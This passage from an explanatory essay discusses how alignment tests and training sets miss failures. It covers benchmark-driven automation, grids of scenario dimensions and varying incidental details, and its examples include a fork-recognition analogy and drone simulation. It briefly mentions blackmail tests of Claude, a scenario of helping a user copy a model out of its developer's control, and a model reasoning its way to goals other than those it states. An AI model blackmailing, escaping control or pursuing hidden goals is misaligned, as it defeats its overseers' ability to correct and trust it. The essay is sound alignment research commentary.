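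The agents had a score to improve because people already knew about the failures and had built tests for them. Chen and colleagues say that unknown and rare failures are a problem for this kind of automation, since the agents have no score to improve without a benchmark. They propose a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. This would speed up the response to a first incident, but the tool could only be used after that incident had happened. They also propose training a model to forecast the failures of the next generation of models from those of earlier ones. Such a forecast could come before any incident, but it would be based on failures that people had already found.

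### Who chooses the dimensions

Every grid is built from a list, and a model that writes the list may omit the same things that it omits from its scenarios. Suppose a generator names ten jobs for AI agents and none of them involves money. A program can then cover all 1,500 pairs of values and report complete coverage, even though the charity's bookkeeper never appears. This could be worse than having no grid, because people are less likely to look for gaps after seeing a score of 100%. Shihab and Afrin similarly note that entirely new kinds of attack can fall outside their own grid.

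A grid still has an advantage over free writing, although the objection is strong. A model that almost never proposes the bookkeeping case may readily include "keeps accounts" in a list of jobs and "favours a relative" in a list of misdeeds. Combining the two lists produces the case. The gaps that remain are values and dimensions missing from the lists, and people can check a list of 60 values much more easily than a million scenarios. They can also compare it with users' conversations, incident reports and lists that experts have written independently.

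A missing dimension is harder to spot than a missing value. Before the blackmail tests, checking the data against a list of ethical topics would not have revealed that nearly all of Claude's alignment training was chat without tools. One precaution is to vary features that seem unrelated to ethics, which is part of the argument in *Broadening the training set for alignment*.

The essay compares alignment to teaching a neural network to recognise forks. If the training pictures show forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is like a lake on an island, a small gap surrounded by familiar cases. If they show forks with three to five tines, a fork with six is like a bay, outside the familiar range in only one respect. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far out at sea because it is unfamiliar in several respects. The essay recommends adding more kinds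 of decision, such as whether a model should help a user copy the model out of its developer's control, and varying the context, length and incidental details of each decision.

Varying incidental details can help even if nobody knows which details will matter, though it can't supply a missing kind of dilemma. If every training scenario about honesty has a short system prompt, the model could learn to be honest only when the prompt is short. If a program varies the length at random, length doesn't help predict the right answer, so training doesn't encourage the model to depend on it. The essay cites a 2016 experiment in which researchers trained a drone's controller entirely in simulated rooms. Varying the colours, textures, lighting and furniture greatly improved its flight in real rooms. The improvement that Kutasov and colleagues got from adding unused tool descriptions fits the same pattern.

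The essay acknowledges that little research has tested this approach directly on alignment. It also warns that training a model to state the right goals could backfire if the rest of its training rewards something else, because a capable model might reason its way to a different conclusion. Someone still has to choose which details the program varies. Documents and real conversations also help with this, because they differ in ways nobody has listed.
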